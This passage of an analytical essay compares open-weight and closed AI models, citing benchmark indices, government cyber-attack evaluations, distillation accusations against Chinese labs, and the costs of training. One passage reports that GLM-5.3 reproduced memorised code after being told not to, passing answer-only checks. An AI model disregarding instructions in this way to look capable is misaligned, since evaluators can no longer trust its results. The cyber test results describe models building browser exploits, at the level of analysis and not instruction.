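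An extrapolation of the trend in June 2026 implied that the gap would close completely around 3 December 2026, though its author doubted it. In Raschka's count, published on that date, the best open-weight model had 337 points and the best closed one, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Closed models had reached the open model's level 93 days earlier. The extrapolation may not have used the same index, so this is a loose test, but a three-month lag isn't close to zero.

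A US government assessment implies a longer lag than most of these estimates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the federal government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model whose weights the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, published on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025.

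To get a single capability score, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted all the abilities and difficulties at once from 35 models on 15 benchmarks, and scaled the result so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. If one model has a 50% chance at a task, a model 400 points above it has a 91% chance. A strength of the method is that hard tasks and easy tasks share a scale, so a model gains little from another perfect score on easy questions. It does assume that models differ along one dimension only, which a model that is good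 at mathematics and weak at long programming jobs doesn't satisfy.

### Measurements in cybersecurity

Two governments have tested how well open-weight models can break into computer systems, and their work is the most carefully documented on any single subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag behind the best closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

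The range of 4 to 7 months combines results from two kinds of test and isn't a margin of error. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as attacking a web application or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 three to ten years, and eight more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

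The other kind of test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which the model has to take over in 32 steps from an initial foothold. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at cyber tasks. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. Unlike a well-guarded company, the networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

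The open-weight models cost much less to use. A full network run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs could differ.

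The price difference matters for the lag because the test gave every model the same number of tokens. For the same money, V4-Pro could have had about 70 times as many tokens per network run. More tokens can help a lot. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, raising the token budget from two million to ten million lengthened the tasks GPT-5.3-Codex could do from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An attacker with a fixed amount of money might find the open-weight models closer to the best closed ones than AISI did, although more attempts won't always help a model that lacks a necessary skill.

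Using different tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, as AISI had on short tasks. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives the model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards points for each step towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the points, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and given it only to selected defenders. For these tests CAISI switched off the filters that normally surround the closed models, so it compared what the models can do, not what the public could get them to do.

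AISI avoided predicting that open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that spring. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, and evaluators disagree about where it stands. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, write for Anthropic that GLM-5.3 resembles Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete attacks without help. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, a difference well within chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in alarm about open weights, but it had little to gain from reporting that a rival had caught up with its own restricted model.

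Other estimates put GLM-5.3 further behind. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index. Publication dates may explain part of the disagreement. Epoch AI published in mid-October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release, so its estimate would include those two months if it counted back from October.

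The table collects the main estimates, including one unrelated to text or code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, describes a test of reasoning about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

| Source | Published | What it tested | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Many benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
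| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks, early 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | 2026 | 291 cyber tasks, by length | 5.7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on cyber | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated networks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photographs | about 7 months |
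| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro overall | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the measurements disagree

The measured gap depends largely on which tasks a test contains. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article, summarises a September 2026 analysis of open-weight models by the research firm RedMonk. Kimi K3 came third on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, but only tenth on the Vals Index, which RedMonk considers closer to practical work.

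The measured gap also depends on the age of the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that every benchmark is a product of its era and that it is a mistake to compare all models over the years on one fixed set. Old tests stop separating models once most of them score near the maximum. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, where the best closed model scored 95%. On a competition mathematics test it scored 98.6%, against 97% to 100% for the closed models. Such scores are almost useless for measuring the distance between the models, and an average that includes many of these tests will make the trailing models look close to the leaders. Newer tests are biased in the other direction, because designers tend to make them hard for the models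 that lead at the time.

By that standard, SemiAnalysis sees a change between 2025 and 2026. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and office tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. RedMonk also looks at usefulness rather than scores. According to @IT, it treats the closed models of November 2025 as the first that were good enough to be useful, and thinks open-weight models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest. This estimate of a five- to eight-month lag rests on one firm's judgement.

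The gap is often bigger on longer tasks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, The Straits Times reports. The scenarios weren't identical, so the ratio isn't a precise measure of the gap, but the result is consistent with the one from AISI's simulated network. Small differences in reliability on single steps can become large differences over a long task. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 32-step job about half the time (0.98³² ≈ 0.52), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about a fifth of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19).

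Long tasks don't always favour the closed models. The open-weight Kimi K3 often comes first on tests of long-running work, including Program Bench and SWE Marathon, according to @IT. Whether the developer trained for that kind of work may matter more than the length of the task.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the best closed models than they are. If a developer trains on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not, the score overstates how well the model handles new tasks. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate of the gap may be too small, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder to public ones.

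Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI then ran the model on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in a different programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named.

On the public SWE-bench Verified, GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the problems, GPT-5.5 solved 81% and Opus 4.8 solved 87%. On the private PortBench, the scores were 42%, 78% and 61%. In odds, which CAISI's statistical model uses, GPT-5.5's advantage over GLM-5.2 grows from 1.4 to 1 on the public test to 5 to 1 on the private one. That looks like strong evidence that the public test overstates how well GLM-5.2 compares with closed models, but Opus 4.8's advantage is 2.2 to 1 on both. PortBench also allowed twice the token budget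 of SWE-bench Verified, and its tasks are probably longer, so some of GPT-5.5's extra lead may come from task length rather than leaked or rehearsed questions. The evidence favours some overstatement, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

A model can also repeat answers that it saw in training. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to, according to The Straits Times, and so got correct answers without working them out. A test that checks only the answer can't detect this. Any model trained on public code could do the same, so this makes an open-weight model look closer to its closed rivals than it is only if it relies on memory more than they do.

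A model's score also depends on the software that passes it instructions, runs its commands and returns the results, and this may put open-weight models at a disadvantage in tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune this software to them. In the mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, which only tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without that prompt, GLM-5.2's scores dropped by 5% to 10%, more than the difference between it and the leading closed models on those tests.

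Better software doesn't necessarily shrink the gap, however, because closed models gain from it too. GPT-5.3-Codex, a closed model, went from 3.1 to 10.5 hours with a larger token budget. The gap narrows only if open-weight models gain more, which is most likely when an evaluator has used the closed developer's settings for its model and left the open-weight models on defaults.

Test results can also depend on who runs the model. A closed model normally comes from its developer's service, but anyone can host an open-weight one, and hosts often compress the weights to save memory. CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's model and ran them on servers it rented. It used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai itself seems to serve, rather than the full 16-bit version. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check its setup, and warned that tests through a commercial host might give different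 results. Epoch AI's table has separate entries for the same model through different hosts, such as Kimi K2.5 directly and through the company Fireworks, but gives them one combined score.

### Exclusivity fails at each level, after a delay

General benchmark scores since 2023 have repeatedly contradicted the claim that a level of capability stays with the few projects that first reach it. GPT-5 scored 150.00 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025, and by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.60, a tie given the uncertainty in both scores. On Raschka's index, closed models were the only ones at Claude Fable 5.1's level for 64 days. The dispute over whether the lag is three months or seven hardly affects the conclusion that open-weight models catch up.

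Matching scores alone would only weaken the claim, but one capability has stronger evidence. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Four months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3. In October, according to Epoch AI, researchers used it to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. They did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Kumari describes how Anthropic's researchers also had it find several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and chain them into an attack that could read files from a visitor's computer. On this evidence, the ability to build such attacks stopped being exclusive in August 2026, even if GLM-5.3 is less reliable than the best closed models or fails at longer operations.

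Kimi K3 is too large to run on a personal computer, according to @IT, so using it independently requires renting or owning powerful hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the most capable models within a year or less. Exclusivity therefore ends first for companies, which can host the capability themselves, and some months later for individuals, who can run it at home.

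The lag also depends on whether and when companies publish their models' weights. Z.ai held GLM-5.3 back for two weeks of extra safety testing, The Straits Times reports, and that delay adds to the lag just as a chip shortage would. RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has been growing overall, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to commercial judgement, according to @IT. Meta, which published its Llama models, has kept its Muse Spark model closed. The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from a handful of companies, among them Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon. If a few of them stopped publishing weights, the lag could grow by many months even if their models were as good as before.

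These measurements are almost no evidence for or against the origination claim, that only a few projects can be first to a new level, because each lag is measured from the date a closed model reached the score. No open-weight model in these data topped a broad index. The closest was Kimi K3, which placed first on some individual benchmarks of long-running work.

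## What distillation copies from a stronger model

Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months on most tests. By the simple formula for the lag, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about 11 months behind. Distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, may be part of the reason the actual lag is shorter. People also bring it up whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, usually to discount the achievement.

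### From the teacher's answers to the student's training

The student's developer collects prompts that call on the skill it wants, sends them to the teacher, and stores the answers with as much of the step-by-step working as it can get. It then checks the answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number, and discards the bad ones. The student has normally already been pre-trained on a great deal of text, so it can write. The developer trains it further on the stored answers, raising the probability that the student gives to each word the teacher wrote. After enough examples, the student tends to handle similar questions as the teacher would, including questions that weren't in the collection.

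A Reuters investigation, published in The Standard as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate them, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Training sets can be far bigger. According to *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on how developers refine models after pre-training, Stanford's Alpaca set of 2023 had about 10 million tokens and the OpenThoughts 3 set of 2025 had about 10 billion.

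The word "distillation" originally meant something narrower. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and in the sense that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w* and *q*(*w*) is the student's, training tries to reduce

−Σ *p*(*w*) log *q*(*w*)

summed over all words. A developer that has only the teacher's text can reduce just

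−log *q*(*w*₀)

where *w*₀ is the word the teacher wrote. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "therefore" 35%. The full version tells the student at once that both words are good and everything else is poor. The text contains only one of them, so the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

Closed developers don't normally show customers these probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what followers do with closed models.

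### Distillation and other ways of catching up

Distillation trains a different model, often of another size and design, on a stronger model's answers. The new model resembles the stronger one mainly on the kinds of task those answers cover, whereas copying the stronger model's weights reproduces all of its abilities without any training.

A follower can also reimplement an idea. It learns roughly how the leader got a result, from a paper, a former employee or a hint in a product announcement, and repeats the work on its own computers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew little more than its general design built a rival, RoseTTAFold, without needing any of AlphaFold 2's outputs. RoseTTAFold scored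 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the training compute.

Independent discovery is the hardest of these to establish, because once one laboratory has made a breakthrough, others know that it is possible and put effort into repeating it. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile.

One model can use several of these routes. DeepSeek-R1 reimplemented the reasoning approach that OpenAI had shown with o1, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also training on o1's hidden reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that R1's training took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If the accusation is right, some of that tenfold reduction came from training on o1's reasoning, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much.

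### DeepSeek-R1's smaller students

The clearest public evidence on what a student model learns comes from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model R1 into progressively smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It trained them on roughly 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Ho compares their scores on AIME (a hard mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (an older set of competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Sizes are given in active parameters, the ones a model uses for any one word, because R1 uses only part of its weights at a time.

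| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as well as R1 on MATH but fell well behind on GPQA and AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four options and guessing scores 25%, it kept about half of R1's margin over guessing, and the smallest student kept less than a fifth. The loss on AIME was just as steep. MATH is the easiest of the three tests for these models, so the gap between a student and R1 shows up least there.

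The compute saved varies with the test in the same way. Ho finds that a developer using ordinary pre-training would need several times as much compute to match the students' GPQA scores, and "multiple orders of magnitude" more, meaning at least a hundredfold, to match their MATH scores. Neither figure includes the compute DeepSeek first used to train R1 or the knowledge Alibaba had already trained into the Qwen models.

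### How much computing it saves

A follower needs broad ability to compete with the leaders, so savings on one mathematics test are of limited use. Ho looks for cases where the student keeps around 95% of the teacher's performance across many subjects and finds two, though neither is a very clear example.

Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one of the improvements in its training, so it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six, and the reduction in compute may not be exactly the same. OpenAI distils its "mini" models from its own larger ones, and judging by their speed, the mini models probably have several times fewer parameters. People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though Ho warns that the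 mini models do noticeably worse on some other tests.

From this he guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, which is probably less than the tenfold gap that many followers face. He calls the evidence "shoddy" and the guess weak.

The lag formula converts Ho's guess into months. If distillation makes the follower's compute go three times as far, a tenfold gap effectively shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag falls from 11 months to just under six. A sixfold saving would cut it to about two and a half months, and a saving of about 4.3-fold would give the observed four. So Ho's estimate is large enough to fully explain the short lags, even though the gap in actual compute remains. But the other possible causes of a short lag would produce the same four months, so this doesn't show that distillation is the explanation.

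Buying answers also helps a follower that is short of chips, because the teacher's owner does the computing. Lambert thinks this is much of the attraction for Chinese companies, which often have money but can't get enough hardware. Ai2 also used other organizations' computers to generate training data for Olmo 3, through millions of processor hours on the US government's Frontier supercomputer and donated cloud credits.

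### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale and against its terms of service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's response. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, aimed at coding and using software tools, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, aimed at similar skills plus data analysis, image understanding and operating a computer. It attributes over 150,000 to DeepSeek, in which Claude worked through reasoning problems, graded answers against a list of criteria, and wrote versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship.

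Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that a follower can start collecting a new model's outputs soon after its release, though it must still train its own model on them.

OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. Google's case involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In an April White House memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. He wrote that the resulting models don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

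The US government went further on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). ThePrint reports that Anthropic published a new report the same month, which attributed distillation campaigns to seven China-based laboratories and linked the operators of the largest campaign to Alibaba.

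China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the companies' behalf the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for sanctions. Distillation is indeed common practice, but it is less clear whether distilling a closed model breaks the law. Some legal specialists told the Wall Street Journal that distillation by itself probably falls short of theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*.

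### How much the followers depend on it

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It supports this with the number and subject of the requests, which is evidence that the companies wanted the data, but its statement doesn't measure how the data affected their models. Anthropic also sells a competing product and argues in the same statement for tight controls on chip exports, so it has an incentive to believe the effect is large. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also points out that the disclosures from Anthropic and the agencies don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

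Lambert estimated from the February figures that, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot AI would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. He thinks that is enough to improve the later stages of training meaningfully, since the comparable Olmo 3 set had 20 billion. He considers DeepSeek's share negligible, but quantity alone can't justify that judgement. At the same rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, nearly as much as the R1 students needed. The judgement is more plausible if it is about content, because grading exchanges are probably short and the censorship work has little to do with general ability.

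Lambert returned to the subject in the summer of 2026 with *How distillation is used today*, which disagrees with the analyst Ben Thompson's argument that distillation was becoming more important. Collected answers are most useful, he writes, when a developer moves into a subject where its model is weak, such as research-level physics, and needs a first set of good examples. About a million prompts get the student started, but it needs much more work to perform like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and that later work accounts for a growing share of its final performance. He also doubts that followers use the most expensive closed models to grade their students throughout training, because that would cost too much for a small gain.

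Lambert's evidence includes a finding from open research that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams that publish their full training recipes have struggled to switch to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. If so, cutting followers off from the best closed models would set them back less than one might expect, especially now that strong open-weight models can serve as teachers. Lambert advocates for open models, which may bias him, but he also trains them and has seen this firsthand.

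Other model developers share his view. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data is a very good way to get reasoning started but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Although OpenAI has complained about distillation, Dean Ball, an executive there, is among the American researchers who think it may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent advances.

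Since mid-2026, informed people have disagreed about the size of the effect without measuring it. A direct test would train the same student twice with equal compute, once with a stronger model's answers and once without, and compare the results on broad private tests. Developers may have done this internally. Blocking the followers' access to stronger models would give a rougher answer. Kratsios expects the followers' models to lose ability as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent companies and mild for firms such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have plenty of their own data.

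### What a student doesn't learn

Among the models distilled from R1, the smaller ones had less general ability, and Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's full range of abilities. Facts take up room in a model's weights. OpenAI's mini models do worst on questions that need a lot of recall, but a method for solving equations seems to fit fairly well in a small model.

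Distilled models may also fit particular benchmarks more closely, because the developer chooses which prompts to send to the stronger model and can pick ones that resemble the public tests. This is another reason to treat the MATH result with caution.

Skill at long tasks is harder to pass on through examples. The teacher's stored answers show the moves that worked from the positions the teacher reached. A student that goes wrong at step six is in a position the examples may never cover, and it learns to recover only by practising on its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, a test or grader scores the result, and training makes the choices behind good results more likely. Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that another model's output can't replace them. Distillation therefore saves a follower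 with little compute the least in reinforcement learning, which is becoming more important.

On-policy distillation is a middle way in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it word by word. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) says this gives denser feedback than ordinary reinforcement learning but tends to push the student towards imitating the teacher unconditionally. The method also requires the teacher's probabilities, which closed services don't supply, so a follower would have to use an open-weight teacher or one of its own.

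Distillation also can't copy a model that its developer withholds. Other developers can still approach that model's capability, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did when it came close to the restricted Claude Mythos Preview within four months. Z.ai probably did this without training on Mythos Preview, though nobody outside the company can be sure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does mention one case of illicit distillation, by an operator its introduction doesn't name, that involved a model of the Mythos class or the related Fable class.

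### Why distillation doesn't end concentration

Distillation helps end the leaders' exclusive hold on each level of capability, but this only partly supports the conclusion that advanced AI is no longer concentrated.

But distillation needs a stronger model to exist first, and somebody has to pay for it. If every follower caught up by distilling, the few leaders would still have done all the original work. So the more of the catching up that distillation explains, the stronger the origination claim looks. The US agencies' "critical core" allegation, if true, would mean that six of China's best-known developers are a long way from being able to lead. Lambert and the Zyphra researcher think the followers could carry on without stronger models to distill, which gives more reason to doubt that the leading group will stay small. According to Reuters, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's own researchers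 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced providers.

A student model can sometimes outperform its teacher. Lambert's example is Claude Sonnet, which for a time was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Anthropic had full access to Opus, though, so the example is weak evidence of how likely an outsider is to do the same.

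### Followers' own ideas

Followers also invent methods. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, credits Chinese laboratories with innovating close to the frontier in spite of limited compute. DeepSeek has two well-known examples. A language model keeps notes on the text so far, which take up scarce memory, and DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) stores them in compressed form, so each chip can serve more users or longer texts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) simplifies reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*, and training uses the relative score

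*aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

so that answers above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model just to estimate how good an average answer would be, and GRPO gets that estimate from the group.

A company with new ideas might overtake the leaders by using distillation to get near the frontier, then spending the savings on those ideas. Ho takes this possibility seriously but finds three problems with it. First, followers such as MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so distillation hasn't spared them the cost of research. Second, testing a new method at scale takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. Third, the biggest advances of recent years, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI, though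 a shortage of compute may push smaller developers to try risky experiments that a leader would avoid.

The saving from distillation applies only to capabilities the leader already has. Once the follower catches up, it has no stronger model to learn from and is back to a tenfold disadvantage unless its own method makes up the difference. Ho can think of perhaps one recent advance large enough to do that, OpenAI's move to reasoning models.

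Ideas also travel quickly in both directions. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning approach within about two weeks of its announcement, which is hearsay but not implausible. Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. OpenAI can use a method the day DeepSeek publishes it, and apply it with more compute. Even distillation runs both ways. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used output from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 for its model Inkling.

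In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) predicted in February that open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind. He wrote that they would need a fundamental innovation to take the lead, such as a hundredfold cut in the cost of training or a way for many groups to combine specialised models. He thought this was most likely to happen in China, because companies there build openly on one another's work, whereas in Silicon Valley friends share technical secrets after hours.

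## Whether the cost of training keeps the leading edge to a few

Lambert's hundredfold cut in training costs would put open models in the lead only if cost is what holds them back. Many people think it is, and cost is the main argument for the origination claim. But people often mean different things by cost. The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only part of a developer's research compute, and the developer also pays for inference for customers and staff.

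Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to serving free users. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and the final training runs are probably a small part of it.

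### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek's headline figure of a few million dollars covered only a final training run, but in early 2025 many people concluded from it that competing with the leaders had become cheap. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares such runs with all research compute at MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The OpenAI figure is an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

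They estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations each one took:

cost = calculations / (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is measured in calculations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of it that a real run achieves. For most models they assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and less for reinforcement learning, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimated 4 × 10²⁴ calculations for DeepSeek-R1. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, that is 4.5 million chip-hours, or about $9 million, so a price in the millions is believable.

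The table gives their results, and the last column multiplies the two before it.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

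Even the two followers spent four to eight times as much on research compute as on final runs. If DeepSeek divided its spending in the same range of proportions, it would have spent $40 million to $94 million on research compute in addition to $9 million on the final run, not counting staff pay. A company with only the $9 million could repeat the run if somebody gave it the recipe and the data, but it could not have developed them itself.

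The shares are rough. MiniMax's depends on the cost of training its video model Hailuo 02, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share is about 12%. Z.ai's research figure leaves out the hardware it owns, so its true share is probably lower. The figures also measure spending, and experiments use chips less fully than a final run does, so research accounts for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

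Denain and Wu also used the shares to test an idea about catching up. A follower that learns from the leader should need fewer experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it. OpenAI's research budget was 35 times MiniMax's, but its final runs cost only 15 times as much. For Z.ai, the ratios are 23 and 18. The gap in spending on final runs is smaller than the gap in research budgets, which may help explain why followers lag by less than their budgets suggest.

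### The 2024 forecast of billion-dollar runs

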